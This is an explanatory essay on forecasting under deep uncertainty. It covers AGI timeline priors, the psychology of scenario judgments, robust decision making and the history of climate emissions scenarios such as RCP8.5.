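New evidence doesn't settle how likely each future is, because a forecaster can update her probabilities only if she knows how likely the evidence was under each future. Suppose she gives the futures she has listed a combined probability of 80% and leaves 20% for "something else." Then an event occurs that had a 10% chance under the listed futures. If it had a 50% chance under "something else," the probability of "something else" should rise from 20% to 56%. If it had a 5% chance, that probability should fall to 11%.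 She can't tell which update is right because nobody has described what "something else" contains.

Shell avoided the problem in the 1970s and 1980s by leaving probabilities out of its scenarios. Shell's planners objected that probabilities assume a complete list of outcomes, as Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde explain in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*.

### Base rates and the choice of comparison

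In many fields, forecasters can estimate how likely an outcome is without listing every way it could happen. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting how many comparable houses burned down last year. This base rate includes fires from causes nobody thought of.

Nobody can count how often a civilisation at this stage has developed AGI, so a forecaster has to choose a looser set of comparable cases, known as a reference class. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows how much the forecast depends on this choice. He asked what probability someone should give to AGI by the end of 2036 if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI research and that it hadn't produced AGI by the end of 2020. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

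He begins with a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year of AI research as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and assume at the start that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $n$ failures, the chance of success on the next trial is $1/(n+2)$. AI research began in 1956, so there had been 64 failures and the chance for the next year was 1/66. The probability of sixteen more failures is

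$$\frac{65}{66} \times \frac{66}{67} \times \cdots \times \frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} \approx 80\%,$$

which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within the first ten. The rule also has a version of the partition problem, because its result depends on how long a trial lasts. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance for the first ten years falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

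He therefore replaces the initial 50% with a lower first-trial probability, $1/N$. In the simplest version of his method, the chance of success after $n$ failures is $1/(N+n)$, and the probability of AGI by 2036 works out at $16/(N+79)$. Laplace's rule is the special case where $N = 2$. To choose $N$, Davidson looks at four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
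|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | from above 1/3000 to about 1/50 | from above 0.5% to about 12% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least informative class because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He finds the first class most relevant, but it rests on eleven past successes, which took a median of 75 years, and leaves out the fields that failed. His central choice is 1/300, which gives 4%.

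This figure still depends on what counts as a trial. When Davidson counts growth in the total work done by researchers instead of calendar years, his central figure rises to 8%. Counting growth in the computing power used to develop AI gives 15%, because he expected computing power to grow quickly. The figure also depends on the start date. Someone could argue that trials began in 5000 BC because people were already trying to automate their work. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, that start date would cut the probability by 2036 from 9% to 0.2%. Davidson answers that technology advances much faster today, so ancient years should count for less. Weighting the years this way gives 4% to 5%.

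He combines several versions, using weights he chose by intuition, and ends up with 8%. Other inputs he finds reasonable give anything from 1% to 18%. It is hard to get an estimate as high as 60% or as low as one in a million from this method, but within the remaining range the answer depends on judgments about which past efforts resemble AI research.

A commenter under *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, calls the method useless because AI research has no clear first trial with a sensible probability. Davidson had anticipated this kind of objection. He uses trials as a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might require, and argues that his inputs affect the result far more than the use of trials does. When he compared the method with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, the yearly chances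 of AGI differed by less than a factor of two after the first few decades.

A more serious limitation is that the method leaves out evidence about how close AI is to the goal. If AGI did not arrive between 2021 and 2025, the calendar-year version counts five more failures and lowers the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/369, even though language models learned to write software and hold conversations in those years. Davidson intends his result only as a starting point for people to update with such evidence, but base rates don't help them judge how far to update it.

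### Does every future have a probability?

Forecasters can respond to these difficulties by giving a single probability, a range of probabilities, or no probability at all. Philosophers and economists have defended each response.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that a person can always state a probability, because it is the price at which they would buy or sell a bet. The prices only have to be consistent with each other. Suppose exactly one of three futures must happen, and someone is willing to pay 40 cents for a ticket on each that pays a dollar if that future happens. Their prices are inconsistent, because they would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whichever future happens. On this view, missing evidence is no reason to refuse to give a probability, since the probability only describes what the person currently believes.

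Consistency alone doesn't rule out either Carlsmith's 5% or Soares's 77%. A single number also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde illustrate this with an example from the philosophers Gärdenfors and Sahlin, in which a woman considers betting on tennis matches. She knows both players in one match well and expects it to be very close, but she has never heard of either player in another. She may give each player a 50% chance in both matches, yet many people would bet only on the first. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight.

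Defenders of single numbers reply that the weight of evidence behind a probability shows up in how much the probability changes when new evidence arrives. Davidson's method has a setting that controls this change. Two people can both begin with a 1/100 chance of AGI per year and then watch fifty years of research fail. The estimate falls only to 1/105 with the setting for a very confident person, but to 1/600 with the setting for a very unsure one. This is a good answer for the forecaster, but someone who reads only "1/100" can't tell which of the two people wrote it.

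Others think a range is more accurate, such as 20% to 70% for the office-work future. On this view, the evidence doesn't favour any number within the range over the others. Unlike a single number, the range can widen when evidence is scarce. One objection is that someone who can't justify 45% can hardly justify 20% and 70% as exact limits. The philosopher Adam Elga raises a deeper objection, that ranges can lead people to turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose one bet wins $15 if the office-work future happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But the first bet loses money on average if the probability is 20%, and the second does if it is 70%. Someone who accepts only bets that make money on average at every probability in the range will refuse both when they are offered one at a time.

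Supporters of ranges can answer that the problem comes from judging the bets one at a time. A person who knows that both are on offer can see that together they pay $5 at every probability in the range. A range can also be useful without exact limits. If a city would build the same retraining centre whether the probability was 20% or 70%, it doesn't need a more precise figure.

The third group thinks that some uncertainty should not be expressed as probabilities at all. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Keynes made a similar distinction in 1937. He wrote that for questions such as the price of copper in twenty years or when a new invention will become obsolete, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability". He did not count roulette as uncertain in this sense, since anyone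 can calculate the odds, and he called even the weather only moderately uncertain.

The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed replacing probability with degrees of surprise, an idea Derbyshire describes in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*. People rate how surprised they would be if a future happened, from not at all to completely astonished. The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so someone who would not be surprised by a stall, steady progress or fast progress can add a fourth future without changing the first three ratings. This avoids the problem of the catch-all. Shackle was mainly interested in "crucial decisions", which change the circumstances in which people make them. For example, a country that chooses one weapons system over another provokes a response from its rivals, so it can't repeat the same choice and count how often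 each outcome occurs.

But people still have to act, and Carlsmith argues that anyone who tries to influence the future is in effect betting on it, even without writing down a forecast. Surprise ratings are also too coarse for many choices. City officials with money for one programme may find neither mass unemployment nor a labour shortage surprising. The ratings then don't help them choose which to prepare for, even if one is thirty times as likely as the other.

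An action reveals much less than an exact probability. If a firm that cares only about its average costs pays $1,000 to insure against a $100,000 loss, it must think the loss has at least a 1% chance, but it might think the chance is 2% or 90%. This weakens the claim that everyone who acts has an exact number in mind, but it doesn't show that the firm has no probabilities. It supports using ranges more than it supports giving up numbers. How planners can choose without any probabilities is a question for decision theory.

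The philosopher Gregor Betz defends possibilism, a version of the third position. He argues that when forecasters have no good grounds for probabilities, they should report which futures are possible, and separate those they have shown to be consistent with existing knowledge from those that nobody has yet ruled out. This list can change with the evidence. For example, a stall in which AI remains limited to four-hour software tasks was possible in 2025 but no longer is.

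The strongest objection is that possibilism makes it too easy to be right. A forecaster is wrong only if a future they ruled out happens, so someone who calls everything possible will never make a mistake. A possibilist can answer that a shorter list of possible futures is more useful, so forecasters should rule out as much as their evidence allows, though for AI in 2045 that may not be much.

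## What does imagining a scenario do to judgments of its likelihood?

Adding an event to a scenario makes the scenario less likely, but readers often judge it more likely. Psychologists have studied this by giving people different descriptions of the same future and comparing the probabilities they state.

### Why a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations would happen that year. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because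 a suspension could also happen without an invasion. Yet the second group's average estimate was more than three times the first group's.

Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The forecasters also made it about oil consumption, and students made it about a flood:

| Outcome in 1983 | Judged probability | Added cause | Judged probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
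| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means of answers on a nine-point scale, so the direction of each difference is more informative than its exact size.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that someone builds a reliable AI office worker by 2035. If someone does, she gives widespread office automation by 2045 a 70% chance, so the chance of both is 21%. If no one does, she gives automation a 20% chance, which adds 14 points and brings its overall chance to 35%. But if she estimates the chance of both by starting from 70% and lowering it only to 45%, she rates the two together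 as more likely than automation overall.

Mentioning a cause has the strongest effect when the cause is plausible but doesn't come to mind unprompted. This may be why mentioning oil prices made less difference than mentioning Poland. People asked about a large drop in oil consumption probably think of high prices anyway.

A more charitable reading of the Poland result is that the detailed scenario corrected an estimate that was too low. No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Those asked only about a suspension may not have thought of an invasion, and might have raised their estimates if someone had mentioned it.

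People can judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it, even when they see both together. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely than the first, but 58% chose it. When the man over 55 was a different, unrelated man from the one who had the heart attack, the share fell to 29%. So the causal link between age and heart attacks accounted for much of the error.

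Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, such as how many of 100 men have had heart attacks and how many of those men are also over 55. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found wordings that reduce the errors. This remedy is harder to apply to AI forecasts, because a year such as 2045 happens only once and there is no group of cases to count.

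### Futures that nobody lists

The previous section left open how much probability a forecaster should give to "something else". Experiments suggest that people tend to give it too little.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the instructions and results. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch of the diagram. One group saw six named branches, while two others saw only three. All the diagrams included "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

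| Cause | Full diagram (93 students) | First short diagram (29) | Second short diagram (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

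In the first short diagram, "all other problems" included the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The category should have received 46.8% to match the answers of students who saw the full diagram, but it received 14.0%. Most of the missing share went to the battery and the fuel system. In the second short diagram, the category should have received 61.1% but received 22.7%.

The researchers repeated the test with 29 professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The mechanics raised their estimate for "all other problems" from 6.0% to 21.5%, when 44.1% would have been consistent. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. However, the mechanics made about 41% of the necessary increase, compared with 16% for students who saw the same diagram, so expertise may have helped. The comparison is rough because the sample of mechanics was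 so small.

Nobody compared the answers with records of why cars fail to start. The 46.8% figure is other students' estimate, and they may have exaggerated the causes they were shown. The experiment shows that the two sets of estimates are inconsistent, but not which is more accurate. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a problem seemed more important when they split its branch in two, so a longer list can also distort probabilities.

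Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found a similar effect in medicine in 1995. Physicians who read short descriptions of patients tended to give too little probability to possibilities the question didn't name.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations for the fault-tree result: people may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which causes belong under which heading, or trust the diagram to include everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to such estimates.

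In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed another explanation, that people start by giving every listed outcome the same probability and then adjust too little. Even experts in decision analysis did this, although people who knew more about the subject being judged did it less. If Fox and Clemen are right, forecasts depend partly on how the list divides the future, as they do under the principle of indifference.

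Starting from equal shares probably can't explain the whole fault-tree result. In the seven-category diagram, the four categories that the short diagram combines into "all other problems" would start at 4/7, or 57%. In the short diagram, the combined category would start at 1/4, or 25%. Even students who never adjusted these shares would show a gap of only 32 points. The actual gaps were 33 and 38 points, and the students clearly did adjust, because they gave the battery far more than mischief.

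### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of these effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, written $s$, which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that $A$ happens rather than $B$ is

$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

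This looks like the way a forecaster turns weights into probabilities. In ordinary probability, though, the weight of an event equals the combined weight of the separate ways it can happen, whether or not anyone lists them. In support theory, listing them can increase the total. If $A$ can happen in two ways, $A_1$ and $A_2$, that exclude each other, then

$$s(A) \le s(A_1 \text{ or } A_2) \le s(A_1)+s(A_2).$$

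Suppose "widespread automation" and "no widespread automation" each have a support of 4, so a forecaster gives each a 50% chance. A colleague then rewrites the second as "a stall, a legal ban, or people and AI sharing the work". If this raises the support for "no widespread automation" to 6, the probability of widespread automation falls to 4/10, or 40%. If the colleague instead lists three ways automation could happen, and this raises the support for "widespread automation" to 6, its probability rises to 60%, though the evidence is the same in each case.

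The theory also predicts that the probabilities of three or more futures will add up to more than 100% when people judge them one at a time. Suppose each of three futures has a support of 3 when named. When the forecaster judges one of them, she thinks of the other two together as "otherwise", which has a support of 4 instead of 6. She gives the named future 3/7, or 43%. If she does the same for all three, the total is 129%.

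Tversky and Koehler report that experiments confirmed the main predictions of support theory, including that the probabilities people assign to the parts of an event tend to add up to more than the probability they assign to the whole. They also found that this excess is larger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies, which partly supports Gigerenzer's objection.

The theory explains the fault-tree result more directly than the Poland result. "All other problems" gets little support because nobody names the problems it contains. The formula doesn't require a suspension of relations to get at least as much support as a suspension after an invasion, so the theory allows the forecasters' mistake. But predicting the mistake also requires knowing how much support the mention of Poland adds.

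The formula also implies that when people judge only two alternatives that cover every case, the two probabilities add up to exactly 1. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 1. So the formula is at best an approximation, though this doesn't undermine the finding that a more explicit description tends to raise an event's judged probability.

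### Open-minded experts

Considering more futures to avoid these errors can create a new problem, as the political psychologist Philip Tetlock found. In scenario exercises described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts considered possible futures for Canada and Japan. After they broke broad outcomes into more specific scenarios, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 1.

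The scenario exercises had the largest effect on the experts Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas, rather than on "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea. Foxes were the better forecasters in his wider research, but here their willingness to take different arguments seriously became a disadvantage. A fox may see how each story could come true and raise the probability of them all, including stories that a hedgehog can dismiss because they don't fit the theory.

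Forecasters can make their probabilities add up to 100% by dividing each one by the total, but this doesn't remove the effect of vivid stories. If someone gives three futures 60%, 50% and 40%, dividing by the total of 150% gives 40%, 33% and 27%. If the first future got 60% only because its story was more vivid, it is still rated the most likely. The rescaled list also leaves no probability for futures that aren't on it.

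### Do scenarios narrow or widen the range?

Planners often use scenarios to make people consider a wider range of outcomes. In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that detailed storylines are more likely to make people underestimate the range of outcomes that could occur. The more detail a storyline contains, they wrote, the more probable most people will find it and the harder it will be for them to imagine other routes to the same outcome.

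Morgan and Keith wrote about projections of energy use and carbon dioxide emissions. Past projections of both had been systematically overconfident. Their argument about storylines relies on research into human judgment, including the experiments above. In most of those experiments, people judged the probability of an event rather than giving a range before and after reading several scenarios.

The ranges people give for uncertain quantities are usually too narrow to begin with. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value falls outside 20% to 50% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, the ranges would have to be about 1.8 to 3.5 times as wide to contain the value 98% of the time. Even experts give ranges that are too narrow. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could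 get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

Paul Schoemaker's experiments, published in 1993, suggest that people tend to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through several contrasting scenarios. The instructions may matter as much as the scenarios. In the house-price experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues, asking for "surprising" values led to much wider ranges without any scenarios.

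Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, accept much of the criticism of scenarios and propose changes to the method. They point out that planners who build four scenarios from two main uncertainties may still leave out important outcomes. If the scenarios include economic growth rates from −1% to 4%, for example, planners have little reason to assume growth will stay in that range.

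The main proposal is to work backwards from extreme outcomes. Suppose planners expect AI to do between 30% and 80% of office work in 2045. They would widen the range, perhaps to between 10% and 95%, and ask what could produce the new extremes. If they found a plausible explanation, they would widen the range again. They would stop when they could no longer explain the extremes, and write down why.

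Planners could also imagine that an extreme outcome has already happened and ask what caused it. Wright and Goodwin cite an experiment in which doing this led people to think of more causes. They also suggest inviting outsiders with unusual views and keeping a separate list of shocks, such as natural disasters, that don't result from any chain of events in the scenarios.

They also recommend describing the future in general terms, to keep planners from becoming overconfident about one version of it. In an article written soon after the 2008 financial crisis, they asked what would happen if some unknown event ended international air travel. They reasoned that managers would still need to meet, so video conferencing would grow enormously. In 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic grounded most international flights and video conferencing boomed, so their reasoning about the consequences was useful even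 though they had not forecast the cause.

Wright and Goodwin argue for their combined procedure but don't test it. The procedure also carries some of the risk it is meant to reduce, because planners have to imagine a cause for each extreme outcome, and the Poland experiment suggests that adding a cause can make an outcome seem more likely. Planners might therefore keep widening the range of outcomes because they are good at inventing explanations.

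The evidence that scenarios inflate probabilities is compatible with the evidence that they widen ranges. Reading one detailed story may lead people to give it too high a probability and overlook alternatives, while comparing several contrasting stories may help them notice more values a quantity could take. But considering more futures doesn't prevent people from giving each of them too much probability, as Tetlock's foxes show.

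Scenarios are better for finding the extremes of a range of outcomes than for judging how likely each part of it is. Tversky and Kahneman say scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or help set limits on its probability, but can be highly misleading as the main way of estimating it. A coherent story in which AI does 95% of office work in 2045 is a reason to include that figure in the range, but judging whether it has a 2% or a 20% chance requires evidence from outside the story.

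## Can plans rest on scenarios that carry no probabilities?

Planners often have to act before they have good evidence about how likely each future is. Many scenario planners think they can do this without probabilities, by testing a plan against several futures without ranking them by likelihood. A government considering a retraining programme for clerks can ask how it would turn out if AI automated most office work, if AI progress stalled, or if the law banned automating clerical jobs. If the programme does reasonably well in every case, officials who disagree about the odds can still agree to go ahead.

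### Starting with the plan

In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) call the usual approach to planning "predict-then-act". Analysts give each future a probability, then choose the plan with the best average result. Lempert and colleagues would often start with the available plans instead, and ask which uncertainties affect the choice between them.

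Planning with scenarios that carry no probabilities is recommended under "deep uncertainty", where people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. Then experts' probabilities may describe the world badly and lead officials to spend money too narrowly. Officials also tend to believe whichever experts give numbers that fit their own values.

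Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in a 2003 book for RAND, turns this idea into a procedure. For the retraining programme, it would go roughly like this:

1. Analysts build a computer model and choose a range for each uncertain input, such as how quickly AI improves and how long retraining takes. They use the model to generate a large number of futures and calculate how each plan performs in each one.
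2. They look for a plan that does well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of these futures.
3. They collect the futures in which this plan does badly and look for what those futures have in common. Perhaps retraining fails mainly when AI improves quickly and the courses take more than two years.
4. They look for cheap changes that would protect the plan in those futures, such as shorter courses, and test the changed plan.
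5. Some weaknesses will remain. The analysts work out how likely the bad futures would have to be before another plan became the better choice.

Planners need only a few probabilities, and only at the end of the analysis. In a 2002 study of climate policy, Lempert and Schlesinger found that the best near-term strategy for cutting emissions depended mainly on two of the uncertainties they considered, the chance of drastic climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate. Policymakers could then choose a strategy without agreeing on exact values for either probability.

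The procedure still depends on what the analysts put into the model. A plan that succeeds in 90% of the simulated futures doesn't have a 90% chance of succeeding, because a different range for one input would change the percentage. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of models, ranges and plans is subjective, and want critics to ask what the analysts left out. They think predict-then-act is probably more useful when science can define a problem precisely or when planners have few ways to hedge.

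### How one more scenario can reverse a decision

A small example shows how much the choice of scenarios can matter. Suppose a government can either retrain its clerks as technicians now or wait. In a fast future, AI soon takes over most office work, and the government loses 10 units if it waits but 3 if it retrains them. In a slow future, the clerks keep their jobs, so the government loses nothing if it waits and 2 units if it retrains them, the cost of unnecessary courses.

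Minimax regret is one way to choose a plan without probabilities. A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best plan for that future, and the rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Waiting has a regret of 7 in the fast future, while preparing has a regret of at most 2 in any future, so the government prepares.

A government that minimises its expected loss needs the probability of the fast future, $p$. Preparing is better if

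$$3p + 2(1-p) < 10p, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{9} \approx 22\%.$$

An official who gives the fast future a 10% chance would therefore wait if she minimised expected loss, but prepare if she used minimax regret.

Now suppose someone adds a third future, in which AI takes over the technicians' work and leaves office work alone. Waiting loses nothing, but preparing loses 9, because the government has moved people out of safe jobs into disappearing ones. The table gives each plan's loss, with its regret in brackets:

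| Plan | Fast | Slow | Technicians' jobs go | Largest regret, two futures | Largest regret, three futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (7) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 7 | 7 |
| Prepare | 3 (0) | 2 (2) | 9 (9) | 2 | 9 |

Under minimax regret, the government now waits whether the third future has a 60% chance or a 1% chance. If the government compared expected losses instead, a 1% chance would raise the threshold for preparing only from 22% to 23%.

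The government could leave the third future out because it seems too far-fetched, but that would be a judgment about its probability. Choosing scenarios therefore partly replaces assigning probabilities, without anyone having to state or defend a number.

Minimax regret can also depend on options nobody would choose. With the original two futures, the government might also consider training many more clerks, which would lose 20 in the fast future and gain 8 in the slow one. This plan has the largest regret, 17, so the government rejects it. But its gain raises the regret of the other plans in the slow future, to 8 for waiting and 10 for preparing, so the government now waits.

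Choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case loss avoids both reversals in this example, because preparing never loses more than 9 and waiting can lose 10. But adding a future in which preparing loses 11 would reverse that choice too.

Robust decision making handles the third future better, because analysts treat it as a weakness to fix. Suppose they find a broader course that prepares clerks for several kinds of work. It loses 4 in the fast future and 2 in each of the others. This course beats waiting if the fast future has more than a 25% chance, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between the other two. It beats the technician course if the third future is more than one-seventh as likely as the fast one. Officials can often settle questions like these without agreeing on exact probabilities, but they can't avoid probabilities altogether.

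### Using AGI forecasts to prepare

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AGI in their 2026 review for RAND. They advise planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to optimise for a particular date. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like 9/11 even if they consider it unlikely, and Sarma and colleagues want agencies to treat AGI the same way, including the possibility that it arrives soon.

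They also recommend triggers for reassessing plans. If AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or had substantially automated more than 50% of AI research, planners would have to revise plans that assume slow progress. Different policies need different evidence. Safety measures should respond to new capabilities, while workforce programmes can respond to actual job losses. Investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines.

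Triggers are useful only if someone can tell when they have been met. "Substantially automated" needs a rule for deciding when it applies, and the best data on AI research belong to companies that may not want to share them. Sarma and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest common reporting standards. Triggers must also come early enough to act on. If retraining takes two years, the government can safely wait for a trigger that comes five years before mass automation, but waiting for one that comes six months before is little better than not preparing at all.

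The comparison with defence planning also doesn't settle how much to spend. An agency can write a plan for every serious scenario, but it can't build a stockpile or train a workforce for all of them, so it has to choose which to fund. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that AI investment and progress will continue, and they don't develop a scenario of long stagnation in detail. A planner who relied only on their review would have a poor basis for judging what preparation would cost if AI progress were slow.

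Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of their review, while people directed the work and checked the facts and references. Early drafts cited papers that don't exist and sometimes overstated the confidence expressed in sources. At least one error, about the definition of full automation of labor, survived the checks. These problems are a reason to check the review's summaries of other work against the originals. Its recommendations are easier to assess because they depend mostly on arguments that readers can judge directly.

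### Forty climate scenarios and no likelihoods

Climate researchers have argued about scenarios without probabilities for more than twenty years. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. It contained 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century. Modellers used six computer models to produce them from four storylines, which differ in how far the world globalises and whether people put economic growth or the environment first. None of the scenarios included new climate policies.

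The IPCC gave the scenarios no probabilities, said none of them was a "best guess", and advised researchers to use several. This approach was close to Gregor Betz's possibilism.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers can't assess a risk without knowing how likely it is. Telling them that a meteorite could destroy the Earth, for example, is useless without a probability. He also thought that if experts gave no probabilities, people who knew less would make up their own. Grübler and Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, which differ fundamentally from the natural systems that scientists usually study. They thought expert probabilities would only disguise ignorance. Schneider answered that scientists often can't measure natural systems either, and have to estimate probabilities for them.

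Schneider was right that users would supply their own probabilities. In 2001 Wigley and Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and used them to calculate how likely different amounts of warming were. The result depended on how many high-emission and low-emission scenarios the modellers had happened to write.

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, tested whether experts share this assumption. At a 2016 workshop, they asked 44 people who developed or used emissions scenarios to compare six ranges of emissions for 2100, two at a time, and judge how much more likely one was than the other. They told the experts to assume mild climate policies at best, and converted the answers of 38 of them into probabilities. The experts disagreed widely, but they clearly didn't consider all emissions levels equally likely. Their disagreement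 supports Grübler and Nakicenovic's doubts about a single expert probability, but it doesn't justify equal weights.

### Probabilities within a storyline

van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, tried a compromise that Brian O'Neill had already used for population forecasts. It is hard to give probabilities for economic growth over a century, partly because growth depends on whether the world continues to globalise. It may be easier if a storyline already assumes rapid globalisation. So they left the storylines without probabilities and estimated probabilities within each one.

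They first identified the inputs that mattered most in an energy model, such as income growth, population and oil resources. For each storyline, they chose a fitting range of values for each input. They then ran the model 750 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. Across all storylines, total emissions for the century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon if governments adopted no climate policy.

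Conditional probabilities like these can limit the overall probability even if nobody estimates how likely each storyline is. Suppose the chance that emissions pass a certain level ranges from 5% to 60% across four storylines. If the storylines cover every case, the overall chance must also be between 5% and 60%. Narrowing that range requires weighting the storylines by their probability. The estimates within each storyline also depend on expert judgment, as van Vuuren and colleagues admit, and Morgan and Keith's warning about detailed storylines applies to those estimates too.

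### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The most influential mistake about climate scenarios was to treat a pathway called RCP8.5 as the future to expect if governments did nothing more about climate change. Many researchers and journalists made this mistake. Modellers published RCP8.5 in 2011 as one of four pathways for exploring different amounts of warming. The number refers to the extra heating of the planet by 2100, in watts per square metre.

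*The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) explains how RCP8.5 became the default scenario for a world without climate policy. The older IPCC scenarios all assumed no climate policy, so researchers who wanted to study such a world had a wide range to choose from. Of the four new pathways, only RCP8.5 came from a no-policy scenario, and its developers had deliberately chosen a high one, at about the 90th percentile of those published. Other modellers were supposed to supply a fuller set of social and economic scenarios soon afterwards, but these came out about five years late, in 2017. In the meantime, hundreds of papers used RCP8.5 as "business as usual".

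The developers had written that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the pathways. But the paper introducing RCP8.5 called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario". The lead author, Keywan Riahi, meant that the scenario was at the high end of the business-as-usual range, and later said he wished he had been clearer.

The 90th percentile is also easy to misread. It ranks RCP8.5 among scenarios that researchers chose to publish, which aren't a random sample of futures, so it doesn't mean that emissions had a 10% chance of being higher. Hausfather cites two estimates of actual probability. Experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, and economists gave emissions a 35% chance of exceeding it by the end of the century. These estimates are very different, but neither makes RCP8.5 the expected outcome. Publishing even a disputed probability might have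 helped to stop users from treating it as such, though those who ignored a written warning might have ignored a number as well.

Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Others defended RCP8.5, the worst-case pathway. According to *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), it was within 1% of total historical emissions and was the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, repeated that it fitted total emissions up to 2050 better than the other three pathways. The match with past emissions is weak evidence about 2100, because pathways that start close together can separate later. The claim about 2050 is more relevant, but it depends on a projection of future emissions.

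### The newest climate scenarios

The emissions scenarios for the next round of climate modelling no longer go as high as SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. Their seven scenarios range from "Very Low" to "High", in which governments roll back existing policies.

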